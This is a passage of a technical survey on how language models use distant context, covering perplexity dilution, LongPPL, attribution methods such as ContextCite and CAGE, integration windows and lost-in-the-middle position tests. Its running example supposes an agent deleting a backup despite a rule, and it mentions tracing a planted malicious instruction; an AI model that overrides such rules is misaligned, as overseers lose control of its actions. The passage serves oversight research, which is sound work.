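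Vakilian and colleagues found smaller differences. Adjectives and adverbs needed long contexts slightly more often than nouns and verbs, and a token's position within its word made no meaningful difference. Their filter may explain part of the disagreement, since it removes the word-initial tokens that are hardest to predict. They also ran these comparisons on news and stories of at most 1,000 tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues measured gains from text at least 2,000 tokens back.

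When a model generates text, there is no real next token to check its prediction against, so Vakilian and colleagues built a detector that doesn't need one. It compares the model's next-token distribution given only the last 32 tokens with its distribution given the full context, and flags the prediction if the distance between them exceeds 0.6. They used a test that does rely on the real token to determine which predictions needed distant text. The detector flagged 80 to 90% of those and at most 5 to 10% of the others. False alarms could still be common, because if one prediction in ten needs distant text, the detector would flag 80 to 90 of every 1,000 predictions correctly and perhaps 45 to 90 wrongly.

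They then used the same comparison, with a much lower threshold, to change the models' output. When the two distributions differed enough, the software increased the probability of tokens that the full context had made more likely. On questions about stories, this raised LLaMA-3-8B's average score for word overlap with the correct answers from 24.0 to 32.0 out of 100. The model's probabilities already reflected information from the story that ordinary sampling did not fully use.

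### How averaging hides the tokens that matter

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on distant passages, and cutting those passages off raises the surprisal of each by 3 nats. That is a severe loss, enough to reduce a token's probability from 80% to 4%. But the mean loss rises by only

0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats

and the perplexity rises by a factor of *e*^0.03, or about 3%. A perplexity of 8 would become 8.24.

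A small improvement elsewhere can hide a model's failure to use distant context. If a model ignores distant passages but predicts every token 0.04 nats better than another model because it has learned grammar better, it will have the lower perplexity, but it will fail to answer questions about those passages.

Losses of this order on single tokens occur in real documents. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected government-report tokens whose surprisal rises by more than 2 nats when a reference model is given only a local chunk of text. If such tokens made up 1% of a text, these increases would add more than 0.02 nats to that model's average loss.

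Other tokens can also hide an effect of this size. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports that a few tokens with very high loss can dominate the mean. If random identifiers with a surprisal of 12 nats each made up 0.5% of a text, they would contribute 0.06 nats to the mean, twice the effect of cutting off the distant text in the example.

### Scoring only those tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this dilution in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* using LongEval, a test in which a model must return the value on a given line of a long list. As the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of Yi-6B-200K fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity rose from 1.49 to 2.08 on the tokens of the correct value, but only from 2.15 to 2.24 on the standard wording around the value. Most of the response is that wording, so an average over the whole response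 mostly measures the part that doesn't require the list.

Ordinary text doesn't come with its answers marked, so Fang and colleagues use a separate evaluator model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token *x*, they compute two quantities:

- The long-short difference is ln *P*(*x* | full context) − ln *P*(*x* | about the last 4,096 tokens).
- The long-context likelihood is ln *P*(*x* | full context).

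A token counts as a key token if the long-short difference is above 2 and the long-context likelihood is above −2. In other words, the distant text must multiply the token's probability by more than 7.4, and the final probability must exceed 13.5%. The method then takes the model under test and computes its perplexity, with the full context, on the key tokens alone. This is LongPPL:

LongPPL = exp(−average of ln *P*(*x* | full context) over the key tokens)

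Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared it with the models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. LongBench includes question answering and summarisation, among other tasks, while LongEval and RULER use artificial tasks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure should have a correlation near −1 with them.

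| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The LongPPL result is strong, but the plain perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.11 runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. The models also had different vocabularies, and a token that covers more text is usually harder to predict, so their perplexities per token aren't directly comparable.

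LongPPL works only if another model chooses the tokens. When Fang and colleagues let each model choose its own, the nine scores fell between 1.64 and 1.92 and no longer reflected long-context ability, probably because each model selected only tokens it already predicted well. MCL is similarly circular, because the tested model also determines which predictions enter the sample. Dropping LongPPL's requirement for a probability above 13.5% also eliminated the correlation with long-context ability, since the selection then included tokens that were hard to predict even with the full context.

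Repeated phrases don't seem to explain the result either, because choosing key tokens by repetition worked less well. Fang and colleagues also went beyond correlations by training copies of Llama-2-7B on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that benefited from distant context. After 100 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% after ordinary training. When the training text was scientific papers, the gain on the same test was at most two percentage points.

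Unlike a truncation curve, LongPPL doesn't show whether the useful text was 5,000 tokens back or 30,000, because it counts everything beyond the local context as distant. It also requires documents with enough key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that scores were often unstable in documents with fewer than ten, and excluded them. For short texts, plain perplexity can be the better measure. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out a model's reasoning and reported rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for plain perplexity.

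### Whether plain perplexity tracks long-context ability

Developers have often cited low perplexity on long inputs as evidence that a model can handle them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* objected that perplexity might reflect only how well a model handles local information. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list three studies that found no correlation between models' perplexity on long texts and their understanding of them, though on short texts lower perplexity does consistently predict better performance. Liu and colleagues also say that a controlled study of methods for extending context windows, by Lu and colleagues, helped re-establish perplexity as a useful indicator.

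*Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence against plain perplexity. It compares 26 models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same vocabulary. This removes the main weakness of the nine-model comparison. The models differed mainly in small design choices, such as whether some layers attended only to nearby tokens. All were then given the same additional training on long texts, and their scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens.

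Loss predicted these scores poorly. The loss at the end of the initial training accounted for 29% of the variation between models, and the loss at the end of the long-text training for only 6%. Perplexity on held-out text did little better, accounting for 39% with the most predictive of 11 samples. LongPPL did much better, with a correlation with HELMET of −0.81 across the 26 pairs of scores in the paper, which corresponds to 65% of the variation.

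LongPPL can rank individual models wrongly. One model with local-attention layers scored 53.7 on HELMET with a LongPPL of 4.28, while another without them scored 42.9 despite a better LongPPL of 3.83. The number of unfavourable design choices a model had, out of four, predicted its HELMET score about as well as LongPPL did, accounting for 67% of the variation.

Despite these results, plain perplexity may still be suitable for some comparisons. If two versions of a model predict local text equally well, any difference in their average loss must come from how they use text further back. Comparisons between ways of extending the same model may come close to meeting this condition. If the models have different designs, small differences in local prediction can easily be larger than the 0.03 nats in the dilution example.

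A model can also make an error and still have low perplexity. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for transformers with common position codes that copy strings of zeros and ones. If such a model copies one sequence confidently and correctly at every length, then at long enough lengths there is another sequence that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For example, the model may copy a long run of 0s correctly but miss a single 1 at the end. If it gives that digit a probability of 1%, the surprisal is 4.6 nats. Averaged over 1,000 digits that it predicts almost perfectly, the error adds only 0.0046 nats to the loss.

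Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the models' chance of copying the final one collapsed, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The researchers note that LongPPL might avoid this problem because it averages over far fewer tokens.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) gives a reason why extending a model's context window could improve its perplexity on prose but not its performance on exact tasks. Slowing the rotations in the position code lets a model cover longer distances but makes nearby positions harder to distinguish. This works well if the relevant distances grow with the length of the text, as they roughly do in natural language, but it can fail on tasks where they stay fixed. Adding two numbers, for instance, requires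 matching particular digits, and the spacing between those digits stays the same however much text comes before them.

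## Tracing an output to the earlier text it depended on

Attribution methods score each earlier token, sentence or passage by its influence on a particular output, which can be a single token or something longer, such as a sentence in an answer or an agent's command. This identifies the passage the output depended on, whereas truncation curves and sufficient context lengths measure only how much recent text a prediction needs.

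*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false as a result, that sentence contributed to the statement but doesn't support it. Measuring how far back a model uses its context requires contributive attribution.

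### Removing passages

The most direct method is to delete one passage, run the model again and see how much less probable the same output becomes. This is the leave-one-out score:

score(*s*) = ln *P*(output | full context) − ln *P*(output | context without *s*)

A score of 0.69 nats means that deleting the passage halves the output's probability. A negative score means the passage was making the output less likely. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a backup, the strict rule lowered the probability of the delete command from 20% to 2%, so its score for that command is ln 0.02 − ln 0.20 = −2.3 nats. A list of the highest-scoring passages would leave out the rule the agent broke, so ranking passages by the absolute value of their scores is better for finding violations.

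Leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every passage. A record of 100,000 tokens with 25 tokens per sentence has 4,000 sentences, so scoring them all takes 4,000 passes of nearly 100,000 tokens each. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, needs far fewer. It deletes a random half or so of the sentences at once, repeats this 32 to 256 times, and fits a linear model to the results:

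ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original output, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in the context and 0 if it didn't. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

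To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the output's probability fell. They also made new random deletions and tested whether the scores correctly ranked the deletions by their effect. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity on news summaries and two question-answering datasets. When a malicious instruction planted in the context had changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

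These contexts were articles or small groups of documents, so the results don't show how many runs a record with 4,000 sentences would need. Both checks, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also describes, test the scores by deleting text, so they can't detect errors caused by deletion itself.

### Gradients and attention weights

A gradient measures how much an output would respond to a very small change in the input. Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, score token *i* by the size of the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the token's input vector *eᵢ*:

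*αᵢ* = ‖∂ℓ / ∂*eᵢ*‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every token, but the method requires the model's weights.

Qin and colleagues applied it to XLNet, a transformer from 2019 that reads text in segments and keeps the vectors of earlier segments in memory. In documents of about 1,000 tokens, read in segments of 128, the last segment received 53.4% of the total score and the first less than 0.01%. An even split would have given each segment about 12.5%. This result is specific to XLNet's design and doesn't carry over to current models.

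Gradient sizes only roughly predict how deleting text would change the output. A gradient measures the model's response to a tiny change in the input, which may not predict the effect of a large one, such as removing "not" from "may not delete". Since gradient sizes can't be negative, small scores on irrelevant text add up instead of cancelling, which is a particular problem in long texts.

Using attention weights takes even less computation, because the model calculates them anyway. The simplest score for a passage is its average attention weight across all layers and heads (a head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer). In the ContextCite experiments, this score came close to ContextCite's accuracy for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a researcher can't assume it will work for a new model.

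Some attention heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the distance of a player's shortest field goal. One head put high weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others put high weights on apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

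Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score(*s*) = Σ *θₕ Aₕ*(*s*)

The sum covers every head *h* in every layer, *Aₕ*(*s*) is the attention that head *h* gives to passage *s*, and *θₕ* is a learned coefficient. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new output then takes less than half as long as a forward pass. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite's approach did with many deletions per example, and training it on general examples worked about as well as training it on the target task. But because AT2 learns to predict the effects of deletion, it should also reproduce deletion's errors.

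### Effective Remembrance

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, remove everything before a chosen point instead of a single passage. Effective Remembrance is the distance between the model's predictions with and without the first *t* tokens:

EffRem(*t*) = ½ Σ |*q*(*x*) − *qₜ*(*x*)|

Here *q*(*x*) is the probability of next token *x* given the full context, *qₜ*(*x*) is its probability without the first *t* tokens, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The value is 0 if the removed text had no influence on the prediction and 1 if the two sets of predictions don't overlap.

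The comparison resembles DaMCL, but it gives a curve over all values of *t* instead of the single length at which the distance falls below a threshold. It also includes unlikely tokens. In the earlier example of a delete command whose probability falls from 8% to 0.1%, Effective Remembrance is 0.079, while DaMCL with nucleus sampling gave zero.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu expect values near zero for very distant text and treat high values as a sign of trouble in recurrent models, some of which depended too heavily on the earliest tokens. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary prose, but in an agent's record, a rule near token 5,000 should influence a decision near token 95,000, so a high value could mean that the model is working properly. Subtracting the value at one cut from the value at the next also doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the effects of different passages can cancel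 or reinforce each other.

| Method | Cost for one output | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per passage | Probability of a fixed output |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes | Probability of a fixed output |
| Gradient size | One forward and one backward pass | Model weights |
| Average attention | Almost nothing beyond the original pass | Attention weights |
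| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights |
| Effective Remembrance | One forward pass per cut | Probabilities of all next tokens |

### Integration windows

Researchers can also average over many texts to estimate how influence typically declines with distance. An integration window is the span of input over which a change in one word noticeably alters a response. *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* (Skrill and Norman-Haignere, 2023) estimated these windows by swapping single words.

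They took 600-word passages from a collection of American English and replaced one word at a time with another that was likely in the same place. They then compared the activation of each unit, one entry in the vectors that the model's layers produce, before and after the swap. With *a* as the original activation and *a*\* as the activation after a swap at position *k*, the window at a distance of Δ words is

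*θ*(Δ) = average of |*a*(*k* + Δ) − *a*\*(*k* + Δ)|

Skrill and Norman-Haignere divided this by its value at distance zero, so every window starts at 1. They call the procedure a black-box method, and it requires no gradients, attention weights or knowledge of the model's design. But it needs internal activations, which users of closed models can't see. Those users would have to compare output probabilities instead.

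The main experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 layers. Of the curves they tried, a mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted best in every layer:

*θ*(Δ) ≈ *c*(Δ + 1)⁻ᵃ + (1 − *c*)*e*⁻ᵇᐩ, where the exponent of *e* is −*b*Δ

The power law's share, *c*, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Both parts also declined more slowly with distance in later layers. The exponential rate *b* fell from 4.386 in layer 2, where the exponential part loses almost 99% of its size with each additional word, to 0.697 in layer 6, where it loses half. The power-law exponent *a* fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12, so the power-law part at a distance of 100 words rose from 0.9% of its starting value to 9.4%.

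The shift from exponential to power law is only partial, since *c* stayed near a quarter even in the later layers. But a power law has a much longer tail, and in the final layer the power law accounted for 20 times as much of the window's total area as the exponential did. LLaMA, a larger model, showed the same lengthening, mostly because *c* increased.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere then tested whether the windows follow sentence boundaries. They joined five unrelated 12-word sentences without punctuation or capitals and compared word swaps at the same distance from the response, some in the same sentence and some in the previous one. A position-yoked window depends only on distance, so it gives the same result for both, whereas a structure-yoked window shrinks when the swapped word is across a sentence boundary.

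The drop at a boundary was 0.003 in GPT-2's first layer and 0.074 in its last. The model therefore moved from mostly exponential windows tied to position towards power-law windows tied partly to structure. The boundary effect also appeared with 8-word and 36-word sentences, with noun phrases and, somewhat more weakly, in natural paragraphs. Paragraph boundaries had no larger effect than sentence boundaries, though the paragraphs didn't always change topic. Training produced both patterns, since an untrained GPT-2 had no boundary effect and its windows were flat apart from a peak at distance zero.

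Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, followed up with a test based on predictions instead of internal activations. They gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 words of English or Chinese text, kept the last 1 to 20 words intact, and removed the earlier words, shuffled them or replaced them with random ones. They then measured how much the next-word probabilities differed from those for the original text. The difference shrank roughly as a power law as the intact window grew, and dropped sharply once the window covered the whole current sentence.

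The boundary effect almost disappeared when Liu and Ding removed the last punctuation mark before the current sentence, but weakened much less when they made the sentences meaningless. They conclude that the models relied mainly on explicit markers such as punctuation. Skrill and Norman-Haignere, however, found a boundary effect in text with no punctuation at all. The results may differ because a missing full stop in otherwise punctuated text suggests that the sentence is continuing, but means little in text with no punctuation. The experiments also measured different things, and a change inside a model needn't affect its next prediction.

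Neither experiment covers more than a tiny fraction of a current context window, since 600 words is only about 800 tokens. Both report averages over ordinary words, so a rule that determines one command 90,000 tokens later would hardly affect those averages.

### Attribution distance

Attribution distance summarises how many tokens back the influential text lies. Let *sⱼ* be the score of the token at position *j* for an output at position *i*. The influence-weighted mean distance is

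*D* = Σ |*sⱼ*| (*i* − *j*) / Σ |*sⱼ*|

This single number can be very misleading. Suppose 90% of the influence on an output is spread evenly over the last 100 tokens, and the other 10% falls on a short passage 50,000 tokens back. The average distance within the last 100 tokens is 50.5, so

*D* = 0.9 × 50.5 + 0.1 × 50,000 ≈ 5,045

The median distance is about 56 tokens, because the most recent 56 tokens hold half of the total influence. The median describes the nearby text well, but it doesn't depend on how far back the distant passage is. It would be the same if that passage were 500 or 500,000 tokens back instead of 5,045.

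The whole distribution avoids both problems. Researchers should report the share of influence in each tenfold band of distance, as here for two outputs with the same mean:

| Distance back, in tokens | Recent text plus one distant passage | Influence spread evenly over the last 10,089 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 11 to 100 | 81% | 0.9% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0% | 8.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 0% | 89.2% |
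| 10,001 to 100,000 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Mean distance | 5,045 | 5,045 |

Shares of the total influence don't show how large an effect is. A 10% share may decide an output if the total is large, but not if it is negligible, so the report should also give the scores themselves.

A single average also depends on how far back the researcher looked. If influence fell as 1/distance, roughly as Barenholtz found for the benefit of ordered context, a measurement that stopped at 1,000 tokens would give a mean distance of 145 tokens and a median of about 32. If the pattern continued and the measurement ran to a million tokens, the mean would be about 72,000 and the median 1,000, even though the text near the output would have the same influence in both cases.

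Most of the influence on ordinary next-word prediction appears to come from nearby text. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) cut the context from 640 words to 80 and found that the highest-scoring words for this task stayed largely the same. When Barenholtz removed single sentences, the five most influential accounted for 30 to 51% of the total positive influence and tended to be recent.

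### Errors at the start of the text

Attention weights can greatly exaggerate the influence of the beginning of a text. The weights always add up to one, even when no earlier token matches the query, and in many transformers the spare weight collects on the first few tokens, whatever they are. If the first token of a 95,000-token record received 30% of the attention on average, it alone would add 28,500 tokens to the mean attribution distance.

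A researcher can test whether attention to the opening words depends on their content by replacing them with different words. If the output barely changes, the attention had little to do with their content. Deleting the opening words is a worse test because it also removes the positions where attention weight collects, which alone may disrupt the model.

Barenholtz's sentence removals provide little evidence that opening sentences are especially influential. After accounting for distance, the first sentences of talks had no extra influence. The first one or two sentences of fiction had slightly more influence than their distance would predict, by about a tenth of the average sentence's influence, perhaps because they introduce recurring characters.

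### Duplicated evidence

Deletion can also hide influence. Suppose the backup rule appears in both the instructions and a background document, and either copy is enough to stop the agent. Deleting one copy leaves the other in place, so both get a leave-one-out score near zero even though the agent's behaviour depends on the rule.

ContextCite handles two copies better, because its random deletions sometimes remove both. If either copy produces the full effect *L*, the linear fit (before the step that pushes weights towards zero) gives each copy *L*/2. With *k* copies, each gets

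*L* / 2ᵏ⁻¹

Each of five copies would get a sixteenth of the effect, less than a third in total. The fitting procedure could then reduce these small weights to zero.

To check this, one can delete all copies together, then restore one at a time. This requires first finding the copies, including paraphrases that may share few words with the original. Testing every pair of sentences is impractical because 4,000 sentences form about 8 million pairs. Grouping sentences with similar meanings and deleting each group as a unit takes less computation.

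A score near zero can also mean that the model learned the fact in training and didn't need the passage. In that case, deleting more copies won't change the output. Changing the fact in every copy is more informative, because it shows whether the output follows the text when the text contradicts what the model learned.

### Unnatural text

An edited text may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's output can change because the text is strange and not because a particular passage is missing. Liu and Ding's experiment shows that the type of edit matters, because shuffling or replacing the distant words produced a stronger boundary effect than removing them.

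One remedy is to use natural replacements. Skrill and Norman-Haignere chose substitutes from the five most probable words for each position, and a method called ReAGent also uses words that another language model predicts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) compared ReAGent with overwriting sentences with end-of-text markers on maths problems, measuring the fraction of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the score. Averaged over four models, ReAGent did only slightly better, at 0.25 compared with 0.23 for overwriting.

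For the backup rule, the best edit is the earlier swap of the strict rule for the lenient one, because both are ordinary instructions. Swapping them measures the influence of what the rule says, while deleting the rule mixes that with the influence of having any rule about backups at all. If different natural edits give very different scores, the score depends on the edit and shouldn't be treated as a property of the passage.

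### Influence through the model's own text

An early passage can influence an output indirectly, by shaping something the model wrote in between. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, after copying the backup rule into a plan near token 60,000, stops near token 95,000 to ask an engineer for confirmation. If we deleted only the original rule, its score would be near zero because the plan would still contain the copy, even though the agent wrote that copy only because it had read the original.

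The only way to measure the rule's total influence is to change the rule and have the agent rewrite everything after it. This takes a lot of compute, and the new run may diverge so much that it never reaches a comparable decision. Attribution graphs approximate the total influence with less compute. They score the influence of earlier text on each piece of generated text, then combine the scores along every path back to the original input.

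Walker and Ewetz's version, CAGE, puts the scores in a matrix *A*, where each row holds the influences on one generated token or sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales each row to add up to one. The total influence is then

*Y* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is direct influence, the second is influence through one intermediate piece of text, and so on. Suppose 80% of the direct influence on the agent's question comes from the plan, 5% from the original rule and 15% from recent error messages, and that 90% of the influence on the plan comes from the rule. The rule's total influence is

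0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.77

A method that counted only direct influence from the input would rank the error messages above the rule. The choice of method also changes the attribution distance, because the plan is 35,000 tokens back and the rule is 90,000 tokens back.

On the maths problems, CAGE raised the coverage of relevant sentences from 0.23 to 0.43 when it used the end-of-text edits. It also did better in all 80 deletion tests that Walker and Ewetz report for the maths problems and two other datasets. The maths test was fairly easy because the irrelevant sentences read "Unrelated sentence." The method's assumptions are a more serious limitation for oversight. If the agent had deleted the backup despite the rule, the rule's influence on that command would be negative, and CAGE would set it to zero.

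*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a related method, FlashTrace, which follows influence back through generated text for a limited number of steps. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, apply the same idea to conversations in which an agent uses software tools. Their method finds up to three earlier turns that most influenced a statement, then repeats the search from each of those turns. The search stops at user or system messages, and the method links each tool result to the command that produced it.

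In one airline conversation, the agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single attribution pass identified the message just before as the source, but that message only confirmed the cancellation and did not mention insurance. The repeated search traced the statement through an earlier decision about eligibility to the customer's health reason and user ID. Tang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. Across four models, single-pass methods found 11 to 38% of the original sources, and the repeated search found 82 to 94%.

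The links between turns were less accurate than one might expect from these figures. With average attention from Llama-3.1-8B, a score that combines missed and false links rose from 20 to 53 out of 100 on the longer conversations. Longer traces also take more computation, because every intermediate turn needs its own attribution pass.

Tang and colleagues used other language models to produce the reference answers and had people check a sample. These answers record where information came from, not what changed the agent's behaviour. Even a search based only on similarity of meaning found 77% of the sources in the longer conversations when repeated in this way. GPT-4.1 had written the agent's side of those conversations, while the models that traced the sources had about 4 to 8 billion parameters and no access to GPT-4.1's internal computation. Their traces can lead a reviewer to the rule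 behind a decision, but to establish that the rule influenced GPT-4.1, the reviewer would have to change it and run GPT-4.1 again.

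## Moving the same evidence to different positions

A position test moves a passage that the answer requires to different places in the input, whereas attribution starts from an output and looks for the text that influenced it. If a model answers correctly when a document comes first but not when it comes in the middle, the document's content can't explain the difference. The position gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst placements. The test measures whether the model uses the passage, because the model has to complete a task that depends on it. It requires only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models.

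### The lost-in-the-middle probe

The standard procedure comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*.

1. Take a question and a set of documents, exactly one of which contains the answer.
2. Give the model the documents, followed by the question, and record whether its answer is correct.
3. Move the answer document to another place, keep everything else the same, and ask again.
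4. Repeat with many questions and compute the accuracy at each position.

The number of documents sets the length of the input. Liu and colleagues used 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, and 20 of them came to about 2,950 tokens. With 20 documents, they put the evidence 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th. Testing only the two ends and the middle takes fewer runs but gives a poor idea of where accuracy falls.

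The difficulty of the task depends on the other documents, called distractors. Liu and colleagues used the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question but that contained no accepted answer. When the distractors are random passages, a model can often identify the right document from a few words it shares with the question. Accuracy rose when they tried random passages, but it still depended on position. They also tested whether models favored the first documents because search engines list the best results first. Shuffling the distractors and telling the model that the order was random slightly lowered accuracy when the right document was at the very start and slightly raised it elsewhere, but the pattern remained.

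A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. This rule is easy to automate, but a model that lists several candidates can be marked correct without choosing one.

Two other runs give baselines for these accuracies. With no documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to answer from what it learned in training, and it scored 56.1%. With only the right document, it had nothing to search through, and it scored 88.3%. The document therefore raised accuracy by up to 32.2 points, and a model that scores 60% with it has gained very little from it.

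The position of the question also matters. Because of the causal mask, a model can't use a question that comes after the documents while it processes them. Liu and colleagues tried including the question twice, once before the material and once after. On a simpler task, looking up one of 300 random keys, this raised the worst accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 16,000-token version from 45.6% to 100%, but it barely changed the pattern on the document questions.

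### What the probe found in 2023

The results for 20 documents come from 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 points |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 points |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 points |
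| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 points |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth document than with no documents, presumably because the distractors made it miss some questions it could answer without documents. Its gain was 61% of the possible 32.2 points with the answer document first, 22% with it last and minus 7% with it in the middle.

This U-shape, with high accuracy at the start (primacy) and at the end (recency), gave the probe its name. LongChat-13B doesn't really fit it, since its accuracy fell after the first document and hardly recovered. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better only at the end, while the 13- and 70-billion versions produced a U. So from the beginning, "lost in the middle" summarized several different accuracy profiles.

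### The same probe on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the probe on models ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They kept the 20 documents and the same five positions, and used 500 questions in each of four languages. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for models that answer without reasoning at length first:

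| Model | Gap in English | Largest gap in any of the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 5.8 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 4.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 (Arabic) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 (Arabic) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 (Arabic) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 (Chinese and Spanish) |

Most models still did somewhat better with the answer at either end than in the middle, but no gap in the table comes close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias.

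Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Accuracy became more even across positions, and they call such models almost immune to position bias. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 38.4% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had missed the most relevant document. The remaining 33.9% had no clear explanation.

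The comparison with 2023 is imperfect because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random. The inputs were also short by current standards. Twenty documents of the original size fill about 0.3% of a million-token window, and twenty documents five times as long would fill only 1.5%. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test and still fail to use a rule that appeared 90,000 tokens earlier.

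### How large a gap chance produces

Even the small gaps in the table may overstate the bias. A position gap compares the best-scoring position with the worst-scoring one, so chance variation pushes it above zero on average even for a model with no position bias.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly wherever the answer is. With 500 questions, the standard error of its accuracy at one position is

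√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

If a researcher drew 500 new questions for each of the five positions, the accuracies would be five independent samples. The highest and lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.326 standard deviations on average, according to the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. The expected gap is therefore

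2.326 × 2.05 = 4.8 points

with no bias at all. About one such experiment in 20 would produce a gap above 7.9 points.

Li and colleagues used the same questions at every position, which shrinks the noise. A hard question tends to be hard wherever the answer is, so differences in difficulty between samples cancel. Only questions that the model gets right at one position and wrong at another contribute. If that happens to a fraction *d* of *n* questions for any given pair of positions, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is about

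√(*d* / *n*)

For *d* = 10% and *n* = 500, this is 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 for independent samples. The gap expected without position bias falls from 4.8 to 2.3 points, and the gap that chance alone would exceed one time in 20 falls from 7.9 to 3.9 points.

"Without bias" here means that no position is better overall. Document order can still change individual answers, as long as the gains and losses balance. A model whose answers didn't depend on order at all would have a gap of exactly zero.

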